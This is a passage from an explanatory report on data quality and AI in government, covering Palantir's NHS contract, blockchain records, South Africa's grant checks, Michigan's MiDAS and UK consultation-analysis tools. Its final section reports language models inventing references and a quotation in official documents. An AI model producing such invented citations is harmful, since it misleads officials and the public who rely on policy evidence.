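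Rights in the software are divided. NHS England owns what it commissioned, including the "canonical data model", a standard way of describing things such as dates, beds and procedures. Palantir keeps its rights in Foundry, the product on which the platform runs. At a June hearing recorded in the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Martin Wrigley, an MP who had studied the contract, said that "know-how" under it belongs entirely to Palantir. Nigel Shadbolt, a computer scientist at Oxford, told the MPs that the supplier will have learned a great deal about how hospitals work and which searches matter to them. A company can profit from that knowledge even if it is banned from reusing patient data.

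The hearing also exposed a mistake about who could access patient data. Patients are still identifiable in the system that transfers data from hospitals to the national version. NHS England's impact assessment had mentioned access only by NHS staff, but outside support staff could also have it. Wrigley said these included Palantir engineers. The minister, Preet Kaur Gill, apologised but said there had been no change in who had access, and that all access was for a legitimate purpose, time-limited and logged. A separate team inside NHS England audits the logs. Its checks may well be thorough, but patients cannot verify this themselves.

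In principle, NHS England can easily leave Palantir. It committed to only three years, until March 2027, and can export its data at any time. In its general listing on the government's Digital Marketplace, Palantir also promises customers all their data in raw formats.

What staff have built using Palantir's tools would be harder to replace. Matt Hennessy, the chief data officer for the NHS in Greater Manchester, compared the platform to a bank vault with safety deposit boxes. A hospital can take its box to another bank, but it has to leave behind some of the tools it used in the vault. Hennessy thought organisations that had very little before the platform were most at risk of lock-in, though they also seem to benefit most from the platform. Greater Manchester's care board avoided the problem by building its own system from components it can replace one at a time. Rob Thompson, the NHS's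 chief digital officer, said that moving to a new supplier can take one to three years, and that improvements to the platform would stop in the meantime.

In June 2026 another committee of MPs, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, urged the government to end the contract in 2027 and either build a replacement in-house or find a British supplier (*MPs warn that Palantir’s increasing presence in the UK public sector*, 2026). The committee's full report, *Rewiring the state* (2026), called the government "worryingly comfortable" with its dependence on a few large suppliers.

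In November ministers extended the contract to 2029 instead. Stan (2026) reports in *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now* that the health minister James Frith called the extra two years "a bridge, not the destination". A new tender will begin in the second half of 2027 and should take 18 months. Frith did not say whether Palantir may bid. Before the decision, Hegarty (2026) argued in *Three questions for ministers to answer about Palantir’s NHS contract*, written for the campaign group Foxglove, that ministers could keep the service running without an extension, because the contract already obliges Palantir to support a handover for up to 24 months.

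The new timetable leaves little room for a handover. Two more years take the contract to March 2029. If the tender starts in July 2027, it will end around January 2029, two months before the contract does, but if it starts in December 2027, it will end after the contract has expired. With 139 trusts using the platform by June 2026, NHS England will probably need the handover support anyway.

### How a blockchain protects an entry

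A blockchain avoids dependence on a single record-keeper. Its blocks are linked by hashes, which are fingerprints computed from data of any length. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same input always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs that share one.

If *dₙ* stands for the entries in block *n*, *hₙ₋₁* for the hash of the block before it and *H* for the hash function, the hash of block *n* is

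*hₙ = H(dₙ, hₙ₋₁)*.

If a forger alters an entry in block 500 of a 900-block ledger, that block's hash changes and no longer matches the one stored in block 501. The forger can put the new hash into block 501, but that changes block 501's hash, and so on up to block 900. An ordinary computer can redo all 400 hashes in well under a second, unless the ledger is designed, like Bitcoin, so that producing each block takes a lot of computation. The main obstacle for the forger is that other members hold copies with the old hashes.

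The protection therefore depends on who the members are. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), which advise on applying the GDPR, describe two main kinds of ledger: permissionless ledgers such as Bitcoin, which anyone can add to, and permissioned ledgers, whose members are chosen by an authority. If a permissioned ledger had five members, all five could agree to change past records, and an outsider who had not saved an old hash could not detect the change.

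### Estonia's hash-linked logs

An agency that holds every copy of a ledger can rewrite it unnoticed, unless someone outside the agency has an earlier hash of it. Estonia uses this safeguard to protect government records and logs from tampering by insiders. The Estonian company Guardtime developed the system, which the state began testing in 2008 and has used in its registers since 2012.

The records and logs stay in ordinary databases, and only their hashes leave. The system joins these hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this with the results until one hash remains. A million entries need about 20 rounds, so proving that one entry was among them takes only about 20 other hashes. The system links the final hashes over time, and Guardtime regularly prints one in newspapers, including the *Financial Times*. To hide a change to an old log, an official would also have to alter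 every printed copy held in libraries.

Estonia's promotional material calls this a blockchain and notes that the tests began before Bitcoin launched. Critics reply that the system has no shared ledger of records and no independent parties who agree on what to add. Supporters can answer that its hashes form a chain that outsiders can check. The critics have the better case if "blockchain" means a shared ledger, because Estonian agencies still keep their own records and decide what goes into them. Admirers of Estonia also often call X-Road, the network its agencies use to exchange data, a blockchain, but the institute that maintains X-Road publicly denied this in 2018.

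Estonia's design makes records easier to correct. An official can fix a wrong diagnosis in the database, and the log records who changed it and when. Estonians can also check online which officials have looked at their data in many state databases, which gives them a practical form of the control discussed above.

### A wrong land title

Suppose a land registry shares a permissioned ledger with two banks, the tax office and the notaries' association. A clerk registers plot 214 to Maria Costa, but the buyer was Marta Costa. All five copies are identical and every hash matches, so a bank that checks the ledger will see Maria listed as the owner. Marta needs the title corrected, and Maria wants her name removed, perhaps because a benefits office now thinks she owns land.

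The simplest remedy is a later entry that cancels the mistake and names Marta. The EDPB accepts that this can satisfy the right to correction in some cases, and land registries have long corrected titles similarly. But the ledger must let the registry make the entry. If only the registered owner can sign a transfer, Marta needs Maria's cooperation even if a court has ruled in Marta's favour. If the registry can override the owner, everyone has to trust the registry, and a shared ledger should reduce the need for that trust. A later entry also doesn't erase Maria's name, which stays in the old block on all five copies.

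Off-chain storage works better. The registry keeps the names in an ordinary database and puts only a hash of each title on the ledger. To fix the error, it corrects the database and adds a new hash. The old hash remains, and a plain hash could still reveal Maria's name. Someone could hash "plot 214" with each of five million names and look for a match, which takes a computer only seconds. To prevent this, the registry adds a long random number, called a salt, to each title before hashing it. Once it deletes the old title and its salt, nobody can practically link the remaining hash to Maria. This comes closest to true erasure, provided that the registry also deletes its backups and that no bank has kept the old title with its salt. The drawback is that nobody can tell who owns anything from the ledger without the registry's database.

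With key deletion, the registry puts an encrypted title on the ledger and later destroys the key. Each title needs its own key, or erasing Maria's entry would make others unreadable too. The banks need keys to read titles, so they would also have to destroy theirs. Even then, the encrypted entry remains on every copy of the ledger. The EDPB still treats encrypted personal data as personal data. It also warns that any encryption will fail in time if the ledger lasts indefinitely, so key deletion hides Maria's name for now, perhaps for decades, but not necessarily permanently.

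People named in a public register cannot always demand erasure. In *Manni* (2017), an Italian builder wanted the companies register to stop showing his link to a bankrupt firm, which he blamed for poor sales of his properties. The EU's Court of Justice found no general right to have accurate entries like this removed, though it allowed exceptions in particular cases. In 2024 it ruled against a Bulgarian register that had published a woman's identity card details and signature without any legal need and refused to remove them unless she supplied a redacted copy. Maria's claim is more like the Bulgarian one, since the registry has no use for her name. A registry that writes everything permanently to a ledger will eventually be unable to comply with an order to erase something.

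### The European guidelines

The EDPB adopted the final version of its guidelines on 7 July 2026. It advises organisations to generally avoid putting personal data on a blockchain, to prefer permissioned ledgers, and to consider other tools if they don't need such strong protection against tampering. If they must record something about a person, they should store a proof such as a salted hash on the ledger and keep the data elsewhere. National law may restrict people's rights where it requires a blockchain for a land inventory, but only as far as necessary and proportionate.

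In the most disputed passage, the EDPB says that if a blockchain was designed with no provision for deletion, compliance "may require deleting the whole blockchain". In their response to the 2025 draft, Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani objected that the Board had overlooked the immutability of blockchains and was out of touch with how they operate. The Board kept the passage and changed very little else, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) dismissed the complaint that it was banning public blockchains, saying that this was unrelated to the substance of the guidelines.

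The Board's advice is for organisations that are still choosing where to put people's data. The critics are right that no regulator can make thousands of strangers delete their copies of a public ledger, but a land registry that writes names to one has created that problem itself and should not be able to use it as an excuse. Calling the advice a ban is an understandable exaggeration, because a government that follows all of it will find few uses for a public blockchain.

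Sweden's experience supports the advice to consider other tools. In 2016 Lantmäteriet, the national land registration authority, began testing a blockchain for property sales with the start-up ChromaWay and other companies, and two banks joined later. The registry would keep the documents, while the blockchain would hold their hashes so that buyer, seller and banks could check that they all had the same version. The partners demonstrated a sale in 2018, but Lantmäteriet never put the system into regular use. One obstacle was that Swedish law did not accept electronic signatures on contracts to sell land. The other was that Sweden already had a digital land register that people trusted, so a blockchain offered little improvement.

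## Data quality and wrong decisions

The right to correct a record helps only if the record contains a mistake. An agency can also make a wrong decision from accurate records if they are old or measure something other than what the agency needs to know. Specialists therefore usually define data quality as fitness for use. Tax returns from 18 months ago are good enough for a study of a country's income distribution, but they cannot show whether someone has money for food this month.

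Suppose a benefits office looks up a claimant, Ana, in a register of employees. The register may list the wrong wage (a failure of accuracy), omit her second job (completeness), still list her at a shop she left in March (timeliness), or give a birth date that differs from the one in the population register (consistency). The remaining dimension of data quality is validity, which means that a measure represents what it is supposed to measure. A correct entry showing that Ana has a job does not show that she earns more than the benefit allows. Software can catch some of the other problems, for example by looking for people with two birth dates, but it has much more trouble detecting an invalid measure because every figure may be correct.

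### South Africa's relief grant

South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the Covid-19 lockdown, for adults aged 18 to 59 who could not support themselves. It now pays R370 a month, about US$23, to people with an income of no more than R624 a month. Software at the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) assesses every applicant every month.

At first SASSA checked applicants against government databases, including the public payroll, the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the tax authority's records of employees. It rejected people who seemed to have another source of income. The tax data could be 18 months behind, and employers did not always update the insurance fund's records. Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at SASSA, acknowledged in an interview for *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (May, 2026) that the agency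 had wrongly rejected many people as a result. People who had just lost a job needed the grant but were especially likely to appear in old records as employed.

In 2022 SASSA extended a second check to all applicants. SASSA sends the banks a file of names, each bank adds up the money paid into a person's account during the month, and SASSA learns whether the total was above R624. Van Vrede thought mistakes unlikely because the program only does addition, but even a correct total can include money that is not income. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, lost her grant in January 2023 after receiving R1,000 towards her own mother's burial.

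A deposit may also be a loan or child maintenance. Howson, Baduza and colleagues (2025) add in *Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* that the check is likely to count transfers within a household twice. If one sister sends another R700 and gets it back a week later, both fail the check, though neither has gained anything. The check also misses cash that is never banked, so a trader who earns R2,000 this way can pass.

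Rejected applicants could appeal, but the rules barred them from submitting new evidence. An appeal therefore mostly repeated the same bank check, which was unlikely to give a different answer. From June to October 2022, every appeal against a rejection based on bank deposits failed. In the 2023/24 financial year, people lodged 10 million appeals of all kinds (many of them presumably from the same people in different months), and 98% failed. The government presented this as evidence that its checks worked. It would be good evidence if someone had reviewed the cases afresh, but repeating a faulty check would produce the same figure.

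The numbers of applicants and approvals for 2022 and 2023 come from the High Court of South Africa's *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025). The 2024 numbers come from Howson and colleagues, and the 2026 numbers come from Damons (2026), a news report in *South Africa* on the later appeal hearing.

| Month | Applicants | Approved | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|
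| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |
| July 2024 | 17.1 million | 8.6 million (monthly average from April) | 50% |
| August 2026 | about 15 million on the system | about 8.5 million paid | 57% |

New regulations tightened the rules in April 2022. The sharp drop that month came from fewer applications, since the share approved did not change. The approval share fell after the bank checks began that June. By mid-2024 SASSA was turning down about 8.5 million people a month.

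Nobody has reliably measured how many of these rejections were wrong. In court, opponents of the checks cited a 2021 report estimating that the databases falsely rejected 4.5 million of 13 million eligible people, or 35%. The report inferred this from the age of the data and the rate at which people change jobs, and it predates the general bank check. Howson and colleagues surveyed 900 poor people who had gone without the grant in at least one month between December 2023 and February 2024, and judged that on average 76% of them met the criteria each month. The survey left out everyone whom SASSA had paid in all three months and everyone above the poverty line, so 76% is not an error rate for the whole system. The researchers also work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case. Still, the survey makes it hard to believe that wrongful exclusions were rare.

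### The High Court ruling and the appeal

The institute and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group, challenged the grant's regulations in 2023. On 23 January 2025 Judge Leonard Twala declared both the database checks and the bank checks unconstitutional. All parties accepted that the databases were unreliable. The government wanted applicants to keep their entries up to date, which Twala called "absurd" because the databases belong to the government. The regulations let a bank result override a database result, but he found that errors in both excluded eligible people.

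Twala's most important finding for data quality was that "income" means money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and that "financial support" means other regular money to which the person has a legal right. The government had counted all money that reached an account. Under Twala's definitions, the burial money doesn't count, even if the bank records it accurately. He also struck down online-only applications, the ban on new evidence in appeals, and the levels of the grant and the income threshold.

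The checks were a poor measure of need, whatever the government's motive for using them. Twala went further and found that the government used them deliberately to limit the number of recipients, but the evidence for this is weaker. The budget covered about 8.5 million people, close to the number approved, while researchers estimated that at least 16 million were eligible. But the Treasury had also cut the budget after fewer people than expected received the grant, so the rejections may have shaped the budget rather than the reverse.

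The remedy can also be criticised. The applicants had proposed a narrower option, under which SASSA would ignore bank results until it had fixed the check, but Twala struck down the provision for bank checks. That leaves grant applicants' own declarations and a questionnaire, although a bank check that counted only regular income could be useful.

The government appealed, which suspended the order. In its appeal papers, it called online verification the most reliable way to handle millions of applications and warned of fraud if the checks end, according to allAfrica's *Government appeals ruling that R370 grant regulations are unconstitutional and unlawful*. Damons reports that at the Supreme Court of Appeal on 25 August 2026, the Treasury's lawyer said that "some compromises have to be made" in a system of this size. SASSA's lawyer, Herman van Eeden, said that replacing the automated process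 with human decisions would cause "administrative paralysis". He conceded that old data could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have it corrected.

That answer depends on an appeal that lets people explain themselves, and the government had already conceded in the High Court that the existing appeal was too narrow. The applicants told the judges that 99% of appeals fail, a "massive red flag" according to Roberts (2026), in *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal*. The argument about scale is more serious, since no agency can interview 15 million people every month. The Treasury also warned in the High Court that counting only regular income would cost tens of billions of rand a year. At R4,440 per person per year, that implies the choice between the two measures affects millions of people.

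The court judgment on the SRD grant was still pending on 25 November 2026, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). About 8 million people were receiving the grant, which the government has extended to March 2028.

The checks are spreading. May found that SASSA's contracts with six banks also cover seven other grants, including those for children, disabled people and the elderly, with a test every six months. In October the government announced that a new data platform, MzansiXchange, will check grant recipients against other public records, as GroundUp's *South Africa* (2026) reports. In *Media briefing on plans to strengthen social development sector*, the social development minister, Pule, said that data matching had flagged over 420,000 recipients for review in 2025/26. SASSA completed more than 240,000 reviews, and about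 160,000 did not take place. These figures do not show how many of the flags were correct.

### When wrongdoing is rare

Even with good data, a good model can flag more correct claims than incorrect ones if few claims are incorrect. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 claims, of which 2,000 are incorrect. If its model flags 80% of the incorrect claims and 5% of the correct ones, it will flag 1,600 incorrect claims and 4,900 correct ones.

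- Of the 2,000 wrong claims, the model flags 1,600 and misses 400. The missed claims are false negatives.
- Of the 98,000 correct claims, it flags 5%, or 4,900. These are false positives.
- It therefore flags 6,500 claims, and only 1,600 of them, about 25%, are wrong.

The share of claims that are wrong, here 2%, is called the base rate. If *p* is the base rate, *s* the share of wrong claims that the model catches and *c* the share of correct claims that it clears, then

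share of flagged claims that are wrong = *sp* / [*sp* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *p*)].

The top of the fraction counts the wrong claims that the model flags, and the bottom adds the correct claims that it flags by mistake. As the base rate falls, there are fewer wrong claims to catch and slightly more correct ones to flag by mistake. The same model gives very different results at different base rates:

| Base rate | Wrong claims flagged | Correct claims flagged | Share of flagged claims that are wrong |
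|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 400 | 4,975 | 7% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 4,900 | 25% |
| 10% | 8,000 | 4,500 | 64% |
| 50% | 40,000 | 2,500 | 94% |

The bottom row matters when an agency buys software. A developer may test a model on a sample in which half the cases are fraudulent, to make comparison easier, and report that 94% of its flags were right. When 2% of claims are fraudulent, about 25% of the same model's flags would be right. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide. The model classifies about 94.7% of all claims correctly, but a program that flagged nobody would classify about 98% correctly.

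Catching more of the wrong claims helps little, because about 71% of the model's flags would still be mistaken even if it caught all 2,000. If it caught 80% of wrong claims, it would have to clear about 98.4% of correct claims, instead of 95%, for half its flags to be right.

The model is still useful, because an auditor who works from its list finds a wrong claim 25% of the time, compared with 2% when picking claims at random. But three in four flags are mistaken, and the harm they do depends on what happens next. The 4,900 honest claimants may never notice if an official looks at the file first, but they lose their income if the flag stops their payments.

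### MiDAS in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency treated such suspicions as findings of fraud. In October 2013 it launched MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, which compared claimants' statements with employers' records and looked for discrepancies. In some cases the software spread a person's earnings evenly over three months, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March seemed to have done both at once. (Australia's Robodebt scheme also relied on averaged income.)

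MiDAS then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account that the person no longer used. If the claimant didn't answer within about ten days, the system could issue a finding of fraud without any official reviewing the case. The agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took the money from wages and tax refunds.

The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that 20,965 (93%) were wrong. A wider review found error rates of 85% for 40,195 fully automated findings and 44% for 22,589 findings that involved staff. The model in the example above would also be wrong in 93% of its flags if only one claim in 200 were wrong. But a low base rate was only part of the problem at MiDAS. Its fraud findings also relied on averaged earnings, which do not show when someone worked, and unanswered questionnaires,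 which do not show that anyone lied. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in 2015, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a lawsuit by claimants.

### The state of government data

Recent official findings suggest that many agencies would struggle to supply such systems with good data. In March 2025 the UK parliament's Public Accounts Committee warned that government data was often of poor quality and stuck in outdated systems. An estimated 28% of central government's systems were outdated in 2024. In an earlier survey by the National Audit Office, 62% of 87 public bodies said access to good data was a barrier to using AI. These figures are officials' own estimates and opinions, so they are a better guide to how widespread the problem is than to how many records are wrong.

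Louise Casey's separate official audit of group-based child sexual exploitation, published in June 2025, found that the ethnicity of two-thirds of perpetrators was missing from the data. Politicians had argued about the perpetrators' ethnicity for years, but the national figures were too incomplete to settle the question.

Missing data also cost British families money in 2025. The tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because travel records seemed to show that a parent had left the country for good. The records often lacked a return journey, but that was poor evidence that the parent was still abroad. Some parents had flown out of Belfast and come home through Dublin, and others had booked trips they never took. HMRC apologised and restored payments to thousands of families.

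Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, argue that such failures come from institutions as much as from databases. They used 43 studies and comments from 21 experts to compile a taxonomy of 13 technological, organisational and environmental challenges that governments face in adopting AI. These include poor and incomplete data, unclear rules for sharing data, old systems that cannot exchange it, and staff who lack the skills to judge it. South Africa had several of these problems at once. SASSA depended on records that employers had to update and other public bodies ran, so it could not fix them by improving its own software.

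The taxonomy works best as a checklist to use before buying a system. It does not measure how common or harmful each problem is. Its experts were based in Europe and the Americas, so it may miss problems that matter more elsewhere.

### Whether better models can make up for poor data

Defenders of automation can reply, with some justification, that poor data is a reason to build better models. The bank check in South Africa only compared a sum with a threshold and used no machine learning, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) presents the case as a lesson about AI. A model that read individual transactions could tell a monthly wage from a single payment for a funeral, and current language models could probably do this well. A model could also learn to give old employment records less weight, and random typing errors matter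 less when it learns from millions of cases.

However, such a model would need more personal data. Banks currently only have to tell SASSA whether a total exceeds R624. To classify deposits, software would have to read who sent each one and why, which would make the check more accurate but more intrusive.

More computing power also cannot supply a fact that is missing from the records. Suppose 1,000 applicants each have one unlabelled cash deposit of R1,000, and the deposit is pay for 300 of them and a gift for the other 700. If nothing else in the records separates the two groups, any model using only those records will misclassify at least 300 applicants on average.

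Errors in past decisions can also carry over into a model. If SASSA trained one on its old approvals and rejections, the model would learn to reject applicants with large deposits. It would then score well in tests against other old decisions, because those contain the same mistake. To measure its real accuracy, the agency would need to test it on cases that officials had investigated properly, including some that the old system had rejected.

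A better model could still help by flagging the cases it cannot settle, so that officials can ask those applicants what the money was for. This partly answers van Eeden's point about paralysis, because SASSA would not have to question all 15 million people. It might still have to question a great many, since cash gifts and loans are common among people with almost no income.

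## AI in the making of policy evidence

Bad policy evidence affects more people than a bad record about one person, because the resulting rule applies to everyone. Suppose a ministry wants to fund school breakfasts and cites a trial to show that they raise attendance. The trial must exist, it must have measured attendance rather than, say, hunger, and other people must be able to find it from the reference. The ministry must also have looked for trials in which breakfasts made no difference. This last condition is the hardest for outsiders to check, because a document can omit contrary findings and still be accurate in every line.

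Officials now use language models to summarise research, sort the public's comments on proposals and draft rules. A model writing a summary may invent a reference, because references follow a predictable pattern of surnames, year, title and journal that it can complete without a real paper. Models that search the web and open the papers do this much less often, but they can still misreport a real paper. They also tend to answer the question as asked, so an official who requests studies in favour of school breakfasts will mostly get those. When a model sorts comments, the main danger is that it loses some. Drafting a rule carries the risks of both unreliable evidence and missed comments, because the draft has to give reasons and answer objections.

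### How Consult sorts comments

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Officials traditionally read a sample, agree on a list of recurring themes, and then go through all the responses and note which themes each one mentions. Consult, a tool built by the government's Incubator for AI, automates much of this work. Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, describe its first trial on a live consultation, in which the Scottish Government asked about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures. It worked as follows:

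1. The software grouped similar answers to each question and proposed a list of themes, with examples.
2. Four officials merged, split, reworded and added themes until they were satisfied. They divided a theme about "all protected characteristics", for instance, into one for each characteristic.
3. A language model read every answer and assigned it one or more of the approved themes.
4. Six officials shared out the answers, looked at each one beside its assigned themes and corrected any they disagreed with.
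5. The software counted how often each theme appeared.

The second step was the hardest. Officials told the evaluators that each round was as tiring as the last, and the evaluators concluded that the process would not be sustainable for future consultations. The fourth step was quick, with a median of 23 seconds per answer, and officials left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of answers.

### The F1 score

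The evaluators used the F1 score, which combines two measures of correctness, to measure partial agreement. For example, a tool might assign themes to answers 90 times, and reviewers might accept 72 of those assignments but think there should have been 100 in all.

- **Precision** is the share of the tool's assignments that are correct: 72/90 = 0.80.
- **Recall** is the share of the correct assignments that the tool made: 72/100 = 0.72.
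- **F1** is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.80 × 0.72 / (0.80 + 0.72) = 0.76.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a tool can't score well by assigning every theme to every answer, which would give perfect recall but very low precision. Consult achieved an F1 score of 0.76 in Scotland, although the evaluators calculated F1 for each answer separately and then averaged the results.

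Two larger trials followed. One covered a call for evidence by the Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales. The UK government published that trial's scores in *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The other covered a Department for Work and Pensions consultation on disability benefits, for which 125 people reviewed 87,738 answers, according to the Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025).

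| Consultation | F1, Consult against reviewers | F1, reviewers against each other |
|---|---|---|
| Scottish cosmetic procedures | 0.76 | Not measured |
| Independent Water Commission | 0.79 and 0.82 (two groups of reviewers) | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits | 0.816 | 0.710 |

Sorting comments is partly a matter of opinion. Two careful people reach only 0.74 agreement with each other (last column), so software cannot be expected to reach 1. On these figures, Consult agrees with people at least as well as they agree among themselves.

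### What the scores leave out

In the Scottish and disability benefits trials, reviewers saw Consult's themes before they chose their own. People tend to accept a plausible suggestion, which raises Consult's score. The design can also make the human benchmark too low. If two reviewers both start from Consult's themes and independently change 20% of the answers, each agrees with Consult on 80% of answers, but both leave the same answer unchanged only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Unless they often make identical changes, they will agree with Consult more than with each other, even if every change they make is right.

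This effect does not always decide the result. In part of the disability benefits trial, two people reviewed each answer collected through a campaign website. They agreed with each other slightly more (0.48) than with Consult (0.46 and 0.42). Consult scored 0.86 in a later round with one reviewer per answer, and the Incubator for AI concluded that the tool matches people and may surpass them. That conclusion does not adequately explain such a large jump. The themes may have improved between the rounds, or the later reviewers may have accepted more of what they saw.

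The government's announcement about the water trial included a comparison that was more flattering to Consult than the F1 scores, but less fair. Consult agreed with at least one of the two groups of reviewers almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. But Consult could match either group, and it could match both only where they agreed with each other, so its average agreement with a single group was between about 60% and 69%. That is still above 55%, but by much less than the announcement implies.

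A blind test avoids the problem, because people analyse the answers without seeing the tool's output. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) reports a blind test of CAT, a similar tool that the department developed with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI. CAT runs several language models over the same answers and assigns a theme only if most of them agree. In the blind test, which covered 11 questions and about 9,100 answers, CAT's F1 score for assigning themes was 0.75. It scored 0.93 on live consultations, where researchers started from its assignments and corrected them. The two tests used different questions and reviewers, so the influence of CAT's assignments on the researchers can't explain the whole gap, but 0.75 is still the safer guide to how CAT performs unaided.

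CAT did less well at finding themes. In the blind test, it found 124 of the 165 themes that people had identified, or 75%. About half of CAT's own themes matched nothing on the human list. The department suggests that people may have missed some of these or thought them unimportant, and that CAT may have made others up. The department did not work out how many fell into each group. A language model judged which themes matched, and its F1 score was only about 0.8.

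How well a tool compares with humans depends heavily on which humans are chosen. On eight of the questions, trained crowd workers had labelled the answers, and CAT agreed with them slightly better than they agreed with each other. On the one question that two departmental researchers had coded separately, the researchers' agreement with each other, corrected for chance, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, while CAT's agreement with the human coding was 0.60. That comparison used just 50 answers, so it is weak evidence, but it gives reason to doubt that "as good as a human" means as good as an experienced analyst.

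### Rare comments that should change a policy

People choose whether to respond to a consultation, so their responses should not be counted like votes. Suppose 300 people write that cosmetic injections need stricter rules, and one surgeon points out that the draft would accidentally ban a treatment for cancer patients. The surgeon's comment should change the draft, but a tool that missed it would have only a slightly lower F1 score. If a tool should make 100 assignments of responses to themes, and it gets 97 right, adds no incorrect ones and misses all three that belong to a rare theme, its F1 score is still 0.985.

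Consult seems weak at spotting reasons that no theme covers. In Scotland, both the tool and the reviewers could label an answer "Other" if it gave such a reason. Consult used the label 47 times and the reviewers 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had wrongly treated those answers as giving no reason. Some of the 793 were the reviewers' mistakes, and Makinson and colleagues report that officials later found most of the missing themes on Consult's original long list. The officials had cut those themes themselves or had let the software cut them.

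In the disability benefits trial, reviewers marked about 3,200 answers (4.5%) as fitting none of the themes. The evaluators reasonably concluded that no common theme was missing. They also found little difference between how Consult and the reviewers ranked the themes, but that comparison left out any theme that appeared in fewer than 5% of answers. Neither result shows whether an unusual comment reached the people writing the policy.

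The Department for Transport designed CAT with this in mind. The tool lists "golden insights", rare points that may still matter. On live consultations, CAT had proposed 90% of the insights on officials' final lists. But officials made each final list by editing one that CAT had written, after reading only a random sample of the answers. In the department's worked example, they read 120 answers out of 5,000. A sample of that size has a 99.8% chance of including a theme that 5% of answers mention, but only about a 7% chance of including one that three people mention.

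The water review handled its consultation responses better than its publicity suggests. The Independent Water Commission (2025) received 50,114 responses, of which 48,345, or 96%, came through four organised campaigns. Policy experts individually read the long submissions from water companies, regulators and environmental groups. These submissions are more likely than template letters to contain a decisive technical point. However, an engineer who made such a point through the ordinary online form had to rely on the software and whoever checked it to notice it.

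Traditional analysis loses comments too. Departments sometimes code only a sample of a very large consultation, and analysts get tired, while CAT processes every answer. The tools may also be fairer than critics expect. The disability benefits trial found almost the same F1 score for disabled and non-disabled respondents (0.819 and 0.815), and the transport department found no consistent bias by age, education, ethnicity or first language. However, the transport department's test included only seven people without formal qualifications and eleven aged 70 or over, too few to rule out bias against either group. The trials support using these tools to count common opinions, but give much less reason to rely on them to find a single important objection.

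### Studies that nobody can find

Missing comments are hard to notice, but anyone can look up a reference. On 19 August 2026, Judge Christopher Cooper of the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Hennepin County, Minnesota v. United States Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), a case that included some very strange references.

Congress gives the health department (HHS) money each year for programmes that reduce teenage pregnancy. Three-quarters of the grant money must go to copying programmes "proven effective through rigorous evaluation". In June 2026 HHS published new conditions for applicants, including a requirement to teach abstinence and "body literacy", which it defined as understanding how the body works when healthy. Three days later HHS cancelled nearly all existing grants. Two counties and two non-profit organisations sued.

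The HHS notices cited public health studies to support body literacy. In a declaration for the plaintiffs, Kate Talmor stated that five of the seven cited articles could not be found as cited. Two seemed to be entirely made up, and the other three had titles similar to those of real articles in different journals. Cooper called this "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". He did not find that HHS had used AI, and he was working from an early record that the government had barely contested.

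The citations were a small part of Cooper's reasoning, and he would very likely have reached the same result if all seven references had been genuine. American courts can block an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignores an important part of the problem, contradicts its own evidence or fails to explain itself. Cooper thought HHS had probably done all three. It had banned "normalizing" teenage sex without defining the term. It had not explained why every programme should teach abstinence, despite evidence that teaching abstinence alone generally doesn't work. It had also required programmes to teach body literacy using proven methods, while admitting a "near absence" of standards for teaching it.

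The case is therefore a better example of the conditions for good evidence failing together than of a court punishing an agency for using AI. HHS cited studies that nobody could find and did not address the research against its policy. Its new notice for proven programmes also no longer mentioned the expert review it had previously used to identify them. Correcting the references would not have fixed the other two problems.

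Cooper barred HHS from applying the policy while the case continues. He did not restore the cancelled grants, because it was unclear whether his court had the power to. One of the plaintiffs had already begun laying off staff.

A similar problem came to light at an earlier stage in South Africa. In April 2026 the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew a draft national AI policy weeks after his department had published it for comment. The news site News24 had reported that at least six of the draft's 67 academic references did not exist. Malatsi said the most plausible explanation was that somebody had included AI-generated references without checking them. Because the policy had not taken effect, the main consequences were delay and embarrassment.

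In Australia, the employment department paid the consultancy Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system that automatically penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. After the department published the report in 2025, Christopher Rudge, a legal scholar at the University of Sydney, found references to works that did not exist and an invented quotation attributed to a court judgment about Robodebt. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used a language model. The new version had 127 references instead of 141, and Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

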